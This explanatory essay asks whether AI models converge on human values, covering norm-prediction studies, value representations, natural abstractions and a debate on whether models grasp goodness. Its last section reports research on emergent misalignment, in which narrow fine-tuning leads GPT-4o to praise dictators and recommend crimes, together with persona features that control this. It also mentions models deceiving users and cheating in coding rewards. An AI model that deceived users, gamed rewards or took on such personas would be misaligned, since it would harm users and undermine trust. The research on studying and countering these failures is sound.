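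There is some evidence that modelling human irrationality would help a learner infer values from behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which a learner that knew exactly how a person was irrational inferred the person's reward better than it could have from perfectly rational behaviour. But nobody has an exact model of human irrationality. Skalse and Abate describe experiments in which wrong models led to large errors about the reward, although the errors shrank as the models improved. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with a different scale of rewards, so passive observation can't always reveal the bias.

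People's assumptions about error also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model trained mostly on American text and one trained mostly on Indian text could therefore learn different assumptions.

A model that only has to predict Ana doesn't need to divide her into a planner and a reward. It can simply estimate how likely she is to praise the salad, order the cake and regret it. The theorem starts with a learner that predicts her perfectly, so it is compatible with the claim that models converge in their value concepts or their predictions of human evaluations. The ambiguity matters when a model acts for Ana and has to choose between what she praises, what she orders and what she later wishes she had ordered.

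Even then, models with similar training could all decide on salad because they make the same assumption. The theorem doesn't rule this out because, like the orthogonality thesis, it is about what is possible and not what is likely.

### Predicting what people approve of

Models are already very good at predicting everyday social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in each of 15 situations. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for every combination. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were.

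GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were new in the summer of 2025, did about as well, accounting for between 82% and 91% of the variation. Even when their estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, each model was more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the models had to predict the average opinion while people only had to give their own. Someone who sincerely thinks that singing on a bus is fine was therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a judgment of appropriateness is largely an estimate of what others in the culture think. Either way, the models clearly learned a great deal about American manners from text.

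When one model rated a combination too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3 points. Random error in the human averages would also make the models' errors look alike, but with about 40 ratings for each combination, it is probably too small to explain most of the similarity.

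Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show people kissing in cinemas but seldom mention how people sitting nearby feel about it. If so, the models' estimates of what audiences approve of reflect what happens in stories instead, and a model that predicts stories better might make the same error.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Models can also learn how human values relate to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including power, achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction, and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values go together, so people who care more than most about achievement also tend to care more about power. Opposite values conflict, as conformity does with self-direction.

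In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested whether the circle is present in text. They used a questionnaire that divides Schwartz's values into 19 finer ones and contains 57 statements, such as "It is important to her to have a good time". They gave the statements to language models and recorded the vector for each. At first nearly all the vectors looked alike, because the statements share so much wording. They then subtracted the average of the 57 vectors from each one, which made the opposites in the circle appear.

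For each of the 171 pairs of values, the researchers then compared the two values' similarity in the best of five models with their correlation in people's answers from 49 countries. The two measures had a correlation of 0.74, so one accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other. The researchers also drew a map of the values from each source and rotated one map to fit the other. The two axes matched at 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

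*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement inside a model that generates text. For each of the ten values, the paper identified one direction in the model's representation space, keeping only what the model uses both when it expresses the value unprompted and when prompted to. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and the values formed groups that fit Schwartz's theory.

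The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have been trained on it and on descriptions of the theory. Pellert and colleagues don't consider this crucial, because they never told the models what they were looking for. But a model trained on descriptions of the theory could have learned to place related statements together without being told to. Even without such training, the circle may partly reflect what the statements mean. Anyone who understands the words can tell that forming one's own views is hard to combine with always obeying rules.

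The circle also shows only which values go together, not which ones anybody puts first, so a saint and a tyrant can both have a place on it. Reversing every rating would leave the correlations, and hence the circle, unchanged. A model could therefore reproduce the circle perfectly without having learned whether people like benevolence or detest it. This is the same problem as Ana's minus sign, though models can learn from plenty of other text that people like benevolence.

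Models can also agree about values without being obviously right. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) had five models match each question in the World Values Survey to Schwartz's values, and treated a unanimous vote as the highest level of confidence. For a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, which Schwartz's theory puts on opposing sides of its circle of values.

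### Differences between cultures and languages

Whose text a model reads should matter little if it learns patterns common to the human species. But if it learns patterns particular to the text that developers happened to collect, it should do worse with people who wrote less of that text.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in 55 countries on 19 survey questions about subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. The paper scored each model by how much more probability the model assigned to a sentence like "In Norway divorce is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never". On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' scores differed far less between countries than people's answers did, with an average variance between 0.004 and 0.021, against 0.075 in the survey. The models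 were also much more permissive, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.47, against −0.58 for people.

These numbers deserve little weight, for several reasons. A difference in log probability is a different kind of quantity from a survey rating, so it's hard to compare how much the two vary. The researchers also counted "don't know" as 0 on a survey scale that starts at 1, which makes countries with many undecided people look stricter than they are. A fairer comparison is whether the topics that divide countries also divide the models' scores. They showed no significant tendency to do so, but 19 topics are too few to rule out a moderate one. Above all, the models were tiny and mostly old. The largest was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, so the study is poor evidence about the models people use now.

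More recent research still finds some flattening. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 2026 studies in which models reproduced human moral judgments better where people agree than where they are divided. The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people do, and matched the attitudes of Western countries better than those of other countries.

Farid and colleagues' own experiments, which they have since updated with newer models, tested how models respond to moral dilemmas in different languages. They gave 13 open models dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set, speakers of each language had supplied the reference answers for that language. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

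The low score may reflect the models' weaker understanding of Hindi rather than their knowledge of Indian morality. But the models were also tested on dilemmas from China, with answers from Chinese annotators, and did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese. If they had learned a distinct Chinese morality from Chinese text, they should have done better when asked in Chinese.

The reasons that models give vary less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations of a Qwen model. In five of the six languages, the most common approach was utilitarian, which judges actions by their consequences. In Hindi, it was an ethics of duty. They then searched the training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases that also occur in its answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched, and the matching documents were mostly in the language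 of the answer. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from quite different text.

If a model had learned similar moral explanations independently from Russian and Arabic writers, that would be good evidence for a human regularity. But the similar explanations came from Qwen and the matching documents from OLMo 2, so no single model showed both. A search for identical phrases is also unlikely to match an answer in Hindi to a source in English. The models may have learned most of their moral reasoning from English text, which makes up most of OLMo 2's training data, and then expressed it in other languages.

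The evidence suggests that models learn both regularities in human values and quirks of the text they are trained on. The circle of values fits pooled answers from 49 countries, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of English web pages, even if part of it comes from the meanings of words. The shared mistake about kissing in cinemas looks like a quirk of text. More specific judgments, such as whether divorce is acceptable, vary between societies, and the models' judgments seem to match those of the societies that wrote most of their training text. Training separate models on text from different societies would be a better test than asking one model questions in six languages.

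Better prediction should reduce the flattening, because a perfect predictor would give each country's answer about divorce as accurately as America's answer about crying on a bus. But this makes it harder to get from good prediction to shared values. As a model gets better at predicting people who disagree, its predictions do less to determine which of them it will side with when a user asks whether divorce is wrong without mentioning a country.

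## Is goodness a feature of the world or a pattern in human text?

Predicting what people in each country think of divorce doesn't obviously require a model to represent whether divorce is wrong. Some researchers nevertheless expect capable predictors to acquire a concept of goodness itself, because they think goodness is a pattern that almost any mind needs in order to describe the world. Models' value concepts would then converge for the same reason as their concepts of trees. Others think the only pattern is in what people say and write. Models trained on human text would still learn that pattern, but a mind that had never encountered people would not.

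The dispute is about whether goodness is more like a sphere or the exact outline of a human body. Aliens who have never heard of us very probably have a concept of a sphere. They have no concept of the outline, although they would soon form one if they came to study us.

### Trees and what people care about

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world favours certain summaries, so many different learners arrive at them. One of his examples is a tree. Someone across a field can't tell how the molecules in its bark are arranged, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out any trace of the arrangement, but the tree's size, shape and kind still make a difference at that distance. A natural abstraction keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it, and the abstraction is much the same for any distant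 place.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagined a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they say and do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nothing in it marks which arrangements of molecules are the values. Anyone who wanted to build a system that pursues those values would first have to find them, and better predictions would not help. Wentworth concluded that the hard part is pointing to human values rather than learning them.

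A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree". Yet researchers who look inside neural networks trained only for prediction can find a single unit, or a direction in the representation space, that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because no real network can track every molecule. It has to work with summaries, and the useful ones carry the information that is relevant to other parts of the world.

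He thought that human values might turn up in networks in the same way. "Human" is as natural a category as "tree", and he expected that humans have values in roughly the sense that trees have branching patterns. Human values are a haphazard product of evolution, but so are trees. He put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that a small, identifiable part of the system represents them.

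Wentworth was much less hopeful that a system would use this embedding as its goal. Developers would have to train it on feedback, which is only a proxy for what people value. The feedback would need to be good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, but noisy enough that the system never learned to predict the feedback process instead. He gave this a 10–20% chance even if the simple embedding existed, and gave the whole sequence about a 10% chance.

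Wentworth later said that the essay had done a poor job of separating two claims. He endorses the first, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. For example, a person who wants to save a forest cares about the forest, not her own experience of seeing it, and "forest" is a summary that picks out something in the world. He came to put the chance that both this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis are true at 85% or more. He is agnostic about the second claim, that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and regards differences between cultures as the main kind of argument against it. Niceness and cooperation seem to him more likely to be natural abstractions, though perhaps only in environments made up mostly of human minds.

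The correction removes most of the essay's apparent support for the extension claim, because a conservationist and a logging company need the same concept of a forest to pursue opposite plans.

### When two learners must share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one learner can be sure that another has an equivalent of its concept. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with latent variables, quantities in the agent's model that it never observes directly, and Bob's may be quite different from Alice's. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

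- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, so measuring any one of them reveals it. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk doesn't help you predict how they move in another.

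Tree species is another fairly good example. Suppose half the trees in a wood are oaks and half are birches, and let X₁ be a tree's bark and X₂ one of its leaves. Anyone who knows trees can identify the species from either, so species meets the redundancy condition. It also roughly meets the mediation condition, since among oaks, knowing the pattern of the bark barely helps predict the shape of a leaf. The mediation condition would fail if some disease marked both bark and leaves, and Alice would then have to include the disease in Λ.

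Suppose that Bob has never thought about species and explains the wood with a variable of his own, which also satisfies mediation. His variable must still determine the species, even if it contains much more, such as the tree's entire genome. If some value of it left oak and birch equally likely, the chance of oak bark together with an oak leaf would be 0.5, because the two always go together, but mediation requires that chance to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

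Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use either the bark itself or the leaf as his variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. So for Alice's variable to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it must be recoverable from the bark alone and from the leaf alone, which is the redundancy condition. The results still hold when the conditions have small errors, which matters because interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all.

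Goodness meets these conditions less well than species does. Let X₁ and X₂ be two neighbours' verdicts on the same act, and let Λ be whether the act is wrong. Either verdict will probably be enough to infer Λ if the act is setting fire to a cat, but may not be if it is getting divorced. Mediation also fails if both neighbours repeat whatever their church teaches and the church condemns 40% of harmless acts. They will then both condemn a harmless act with probability 0.4, whereas mediation requires 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so knowing that the act is harmless leaves most of their agreement unexplained.

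The church's teaching completely explains the correlation between the two verdicts. The teaching can be inferred from either verdict, and once it is known, neither verdict adds any information about the other. The natural latent is therefore what the church condemns, and the theorem guarantees that any predictor that fully explains the verdicts will contain it. Alice and Bob will agree perfectly, but only about what the church condemns.

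Narrower moral concepts have a better chance of being features of the world. Wentworth and Lorell describe flipping a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will almost certainly come up more often in both. Similarly, either of two batches of a thousand deals would show whether a trader usually keeps her promises. Anyone who wants to predict her dealings needs some equivalent of the concept of promise-keeping, which fits Wentworth's hunch about cooperation. But a swindler looking for trusting partners needs that concept as much as an honest customer does.

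A moral realist can object that verdicts were the wrong observations to choose. If goodness consists partly in how an act affects people's lives, as Nicholas Sturgeon's view of wrongness would allow, it should leave traces in their health, their faces and their letters as well as in their opinions. It might then be a natural latent over those traces. The realist would have to say which observations goodness explains and show that it explains them better than a summary of human opinion does. Similar value concepts across models trained on human text don't show this, because the theorem predicts them in the church case too.

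### Convergence that could break

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), Jan Kulveit offers a less ambitious explanation of why minds share concepts. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both had to move fast through water. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water and look nothing like them, because the common shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Kulveit thinks that concepts also converge when learners face similar data and pressures, and that the result can depend on something the learners happen to share.

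Some of the pressures are nearly universal. An exact physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and speed, are enough for many purposes. Since no mind has unlimited computing power, Kulveit expects even aliens to have concepts of objects, arithmetic and geometry. He would expect them to have concepts of apples, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. He thinks natural latents are one important source of convergence, but that when similar learners agree, their similarity may be the cause.

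His main example is image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about which natural photographs show apples, but its concept of an apple quickly diverges from theirs when images are altered or optimized. If someone changes a photograph of an apple so slightly that people barely notice, the network may confidently call it a toaster. And people wouldn't recognize an image optimized to look as much like an apple as possible to the network as an ideal apple.

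Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. When they optimized images to fool these classifiers, the changes made sense to people. An attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow, and one that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and gave it spikes. Kulveit infers that human-like visual concepts are convergent but depend on a feature of the network's design. Other researchers later disputed how well the method resists attack, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his idea than as evidence for it.

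The two views make different predictions about a model that applies strong optimization to its concept of good. For example, a model might search through millions of possible ways to run a city for the one it rates highest. If its concept is a natural abstraction that people share, the winner should be like the dinosaur, perhaps surprising but recognizably better in ways people care about. If the concept has merely converged under similar pressures, the winner could be like the altered apple, a city that the model rates highly but people would find pointless or dreadful. Kulveit says he doesn't know which view is true, but he thinks the second possibility is a reason to be wary of further reinforcement learning and of handing important decisions over to AI systems.

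Both views predict that models will agree with people and with one another about ordinary cases, so such agreement can't decide between the views. A better test would be to optimize hard for what one model's concept of goodness rates highly, then have other models and people judge the result. People would have to be among the judges, because separately trained models could all share a flaw.

Even a natural latent may stop being one under optimization. Alice and Bob's theorem assumes that they make the same predictions about the observations, and it averages errors over those observations, so very rare cases hardly count. A search for the highest-rated city looks for such cases. In the wood, species would stop being a natural latent if somebody started making plastic oak leaves. The strong view therefore needs the two conditions to hold in the world that optimization would create, which no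 sample of existing text can establish.

Some readers of Kulveit's essay doubted that the two hypotheses differ much. One commenter argues that if the pressures are just to predict well and to use little time and memory, nearly all learners face them, and concepts that converge for this reason are as natural as anyone could want. The same commenter guesses that the human concept of "good" is not one of them. Another suggests that goodness is a convergent concept for intelligent social primates, which would explain why human cultures share it, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might have no use for it. Learning from human writing may be enough to give a language model the concept, but the concept would then come from that writing and not from anything that prediction in general requires.

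### Has a model already grasped it?

The most direct claim that models have found goodness comes from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and directs a programme on safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA. He debated it in *Dialogue* (2026) with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that help people coordinate, including on slowing AI progress. Davidad thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and "grokked" a natural abstraction of good, meaning they understood its principle.

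He had held something like this view until 2012, but gave it up because the success of Google DeepMind's game-playing systems showed him that strategic skill could develop without any moral understanding. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability in practice is to learn nearly all human concepts, including good, and make them more coherent.

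His evidence comes mostly from long conversations. He says that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the quality he means at all. He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it behave badly much more widely. He argues that if bad conduct generalizes like this, good conduct should too. The research suggests that models group many kinds of bad conduct together. But human writers also group them together, so a model that had only learned the pattern in their text would probably generalize the same way.

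Alfour thinks that neither humans nor models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. He says people reason tolerably well about situations close to their experience, but their intuitions and moral systems both fail badly elsewhere. Models seem even more confused to him, since they give contradictory answers depending on the prompt and often deceive their users. He thinks a model can learn how people understand goodness more easily than what goodness is.

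Davidad agrees that models still deceive people. He blames reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which has rewarded cheating, and the hostile tone of many instructions that developers place before a conversation. He adds that understanding a principle doesn't prevent all mistakes. A student who understands differentiation can still get an exam question wrong, but makes different errors from one who doesn't and improves faster with practice. This distinction is reasonable and could be tested by checking whether the errors of successive models change in kind as well as become rarer, but neither of them offers such a comparison.

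Alfour's sharpest objection is to treating conversations with models as evidence. He argues that people who spend hundreds of hours with anything come to share its associations and tastes, and that those who get nothing out of talking to models stop, so the people who remain will tend to find models wise. Davidad accepts that such conversations change a person, and says he would have stayed away from models if he cared only about his own epistemic integrity. An impression formed this way is weak evidence that a model has discovered the good, because a model that had learned to reflect the values of thoughtful users would leave the same impression.

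Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a moral and political philosopher, defends a narrower claim on less personal evidence. It notes that models decide for millions of users which requests to answer and which to deflect, and takes their success as a sign that they are "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind". Like models' accurate predictions of moral judgments, this success shows considerable competence with human norms, whatever its source. A reader's comment under *Dialogue*, however, reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes took the position dominant in whatever language the user wrote in, and moralized more about drug use when asked in Russian. A model guided by a single concept of good should not do this, although these are one reader's observations of older models.

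Davidad and Alfour came closest to a decisive test when they compared morality with calculus. Davidad suggested that aliens would compute integrals with mostly the same methods as we do, even though no method works for every integral. Alfour replied that if morality were like this, people would by now have an agreed definition of it and whole classes of solved problems. Davidad offered the rights to life and property, the rule of law and progress on animal welfare as examples, and pointed out that mathematicians defined the integral only many centuries after finding the area of a circle. Alfour argued that the many exceptions to those rights show that nobody understands them yet.

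Alfour then listed what would count as progress: reliable solutions to coordination problems, knowledge of how to bring up children well, and answers to questions such as abortion and euthanasia that become common knowledge. Davidad predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will dissolve by 2032. Alfour thought this prediction was too far removed from present conditions to bet humanity's future on. They agreed that nobody should trust today's models with critical tasks, but still disagreed about whether to slow AI down.

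A later agreement about abortion wouldn't settle their dispute either, since models that talk to a billion people could persuade them to agree. Alfour saw this problem and asked that the solutions not spread through "mass LLM psychosis". Davidad's claim requires a way to check a model's moral answers that doesn't depend on the people who talk to it or the text it learned from. Calculus has such a check, because anyone can measure the area under a curve.

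In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Davidad tells Vals that he believes minds across many universes choose which other minds to simulate, and that the ethical ways of being are those the largest coalition of these minds would choose. Goodness would then be independent of human minds and very hard to observe. He doesn't expect models to find it by prediction alone, or without human help. He says the right starting points for reflection may take gigabits of information to specify, and that reward alone would almost never lead a system to one of them. He still regards AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, as an example of how to build a cold and amoral optimizer. In his view, human literature supplies the missing information, and models are supposed to work out the rest by reflection.

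### Agreement after reflection

According to the convergent morality thesis, more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would come to share the same values if they thought for long enough, even if they started with different ones. This could be true even if there were no moral facts to discover. As *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out, an antirealist follower of Kant and a realist could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are really true. Another realist might expect people never to agree but still hold that one set of values is correct.

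Defenders of the thesis point out that people who give up a moral view can often explain why in terms that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and that many people give extra weight to the opinions of those who have thought longest about a question. Both seem truer of ethics than of taste. Critics answer that this shows only that people who already have a lot in common can make progress together, and that some of their agreement may be conformity.

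Suppose that one society ultimately values paperclips and another values staples. On reflection, both would probably come to forbid theft, because widespread theft would make it harder to produce either. But this reflection would give the first society no reason to prefer staples. Human morality may likewise have one part that any reflective society would work out and another that depends on the values we started with.

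If the thesis is true, an AI system would not need a complete list of human values. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* says it would need the skill of moral reflection, a commitment to using it, and reasonable starting points, such as pointers to things that people value. The essay suggests that the skill may be simpler than the values. It also calls the plan scary, because a system that reflected badly might not fail gracefully, and says that nobody knows how to be confident that the skill would keep working in a superintelligent system. Text can provide starting points and examples of reflection, but it can't show that two systems that reflect in different ways will reach the same values.

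In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead even human beings to the same values. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it. They mean a motivation to promote whatever turns out to be best. Someone who would keep helping the poor just as before, even after learning that something else was better, lacks that motivation.

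They are not much reassured that people everywhere want health, wealth and freedom. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty and has to decide what to use them for. One person might then want as much pleasure as possible and another to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and each might find the other's ideal nearly worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move much further apart as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

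Past moral progress doesn't impress them much more. The people who judge that history has moved in the right direction were shaped by modern values, so their judgment is unsurprising. Many past improvements also happened because mistreated groups protested and organized. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds might not if their designers made them never complain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider what would follow if there are moral facts. The correct moral view would probably seem strange or even alien to most people. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may avoid learning facts that would make them act against their own interests. If they don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't. A realist who expects convergence therefore needs a way for minds to detect the moral facts and a reason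 for them to care, and no record of human judgment supplies either.

If there are no moral facts, an accurate moral view might be the one a person would reach after ideal reflection. But people can choose different ways to reflect, and an antirealist has no grounds for calling one of them correct. An antirealist who expects values to converge therefore needs a shared procedure for reflection as well as shared data. People may differ on how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments should persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from where they started. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, they would still have to agree on which of the countless experiences a computer could support are best.

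The standard is demanding because Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of what is valuable. They think it more likely that a minority will come to hold the right view and bargain with everyone else. Their argument also concerns conditions very unlike the present. Models could fail to meet this standard completely and still agree about white lies, lost wallets and most other things people ask them about.

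## Does a model that represents a value also hold it?

A capable language model can predict that most people would say to return a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and it may have a good concept of honesty. A long-standing objection in AI alignment is that this doesn't make a system honest. On this view, a very capable system will know what people value, just as it knows chemistry, and use that knowledge to pursue whatever goals it has.

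The objection is close to Hume's claim that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act, but researchers can test it experimentally in language models. They can change a model's behavior with a small amount of training and then check whether its concepts have changed too.

### A saint and a swindler in one network

To predict text well, a model has to predict how people think and act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A base model from the AI company Anthropic continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. That takes some model of what Linda believes and what David wants, just as continuing a quarrel on a web forum takes some model of the people arguing. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate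 personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A model that infers these can more easily predict what the speaker will say next.

One can write such a prediction as an average over possible speakers:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(speaker | question) × P(answer | speaker, question)

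If 5% of the people who might be answering the question about the wallet are swindlers, and only swindlers say to keep the cash, a perfect predictor will give that answer 5% of the time. It should give that answer much more often if the preceding text shows that the speaker is a swindler. Pretraining penalizes a model both for making the swindler too kind and for making the saint too greedy. Better predictors therefore imitate both characters more accurately, and the prediction task does not favor either one.

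Post-training does select among characters, because it uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, it mostly refines the model's picture of that character, using personas the model learned in pretraining. Each training example then works like evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to give certain harmful medical advice. One example of the Assistant giving that advice cuts the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes the Assistant more likely to be malicious, by about 25 to 1.

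Real training adjusts connection strengths in small steps, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this comparison. But the comparison still predicts that a little training could change a model's behavior on subjects the training never covered.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

That is what happens in emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests that the Assistant answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) summarizes the results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions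 it had registered in advance.

In the control experiment, which presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This fits the account in terms of evidence, because a well-meaning character is about as likely as a malicious one to write insecure code for someone who needs it for teaching.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect beyond code. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in any of the fields, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank. A version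 of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers, and this too caused misalignment. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

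The effect has limits. When bad data was mixed with good, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the mixture. Natural human errors, such as those in mathematics answers, caused almost no misalignment in the ordinary GPT-4o unless the model also became incoherent. The control for intent doesn't always work in smaller models either. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Betley and colleagues' data, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5–8.0%. In the first training step, the insecure version did push the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version, but only by about 7%.

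Training can reverse the change just as quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The reversal was easier in both cases because OpenAI's post-training had already put the model in the state to which it was returning.

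### Directions for good and bad conduct

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for what changes inside such models. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team used the method Yu and colleagues had applied to moral concerns, subtracting the average vector for a misaligned model's aligned answers from the average for its misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's vectors made the model misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

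Models trained on different data may even rely on the same parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, by how far each pushed the original model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

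These rates come from only nine prompts. The copies also began as one network, so it isn't very surprising that they changed in the same places. The result shows that different kinds of bad training use the same existing mechanisms in that network, but not that networks different companies trained from scratch would share them.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found persona features without starting from a list of good and bad answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity increased most after training on bad advice, and tested each one by adding it to GPT-4o's vectors. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable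 characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm.

In the team's experiments with bad data, the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. Its activity rose when 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models.

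Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a description of a trait, such as evil. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and a second model discards answers that don't match the prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers. Adding a positive multiple of the evil vector while the model writes makes its answers more evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, notes that a negative multiple can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident.

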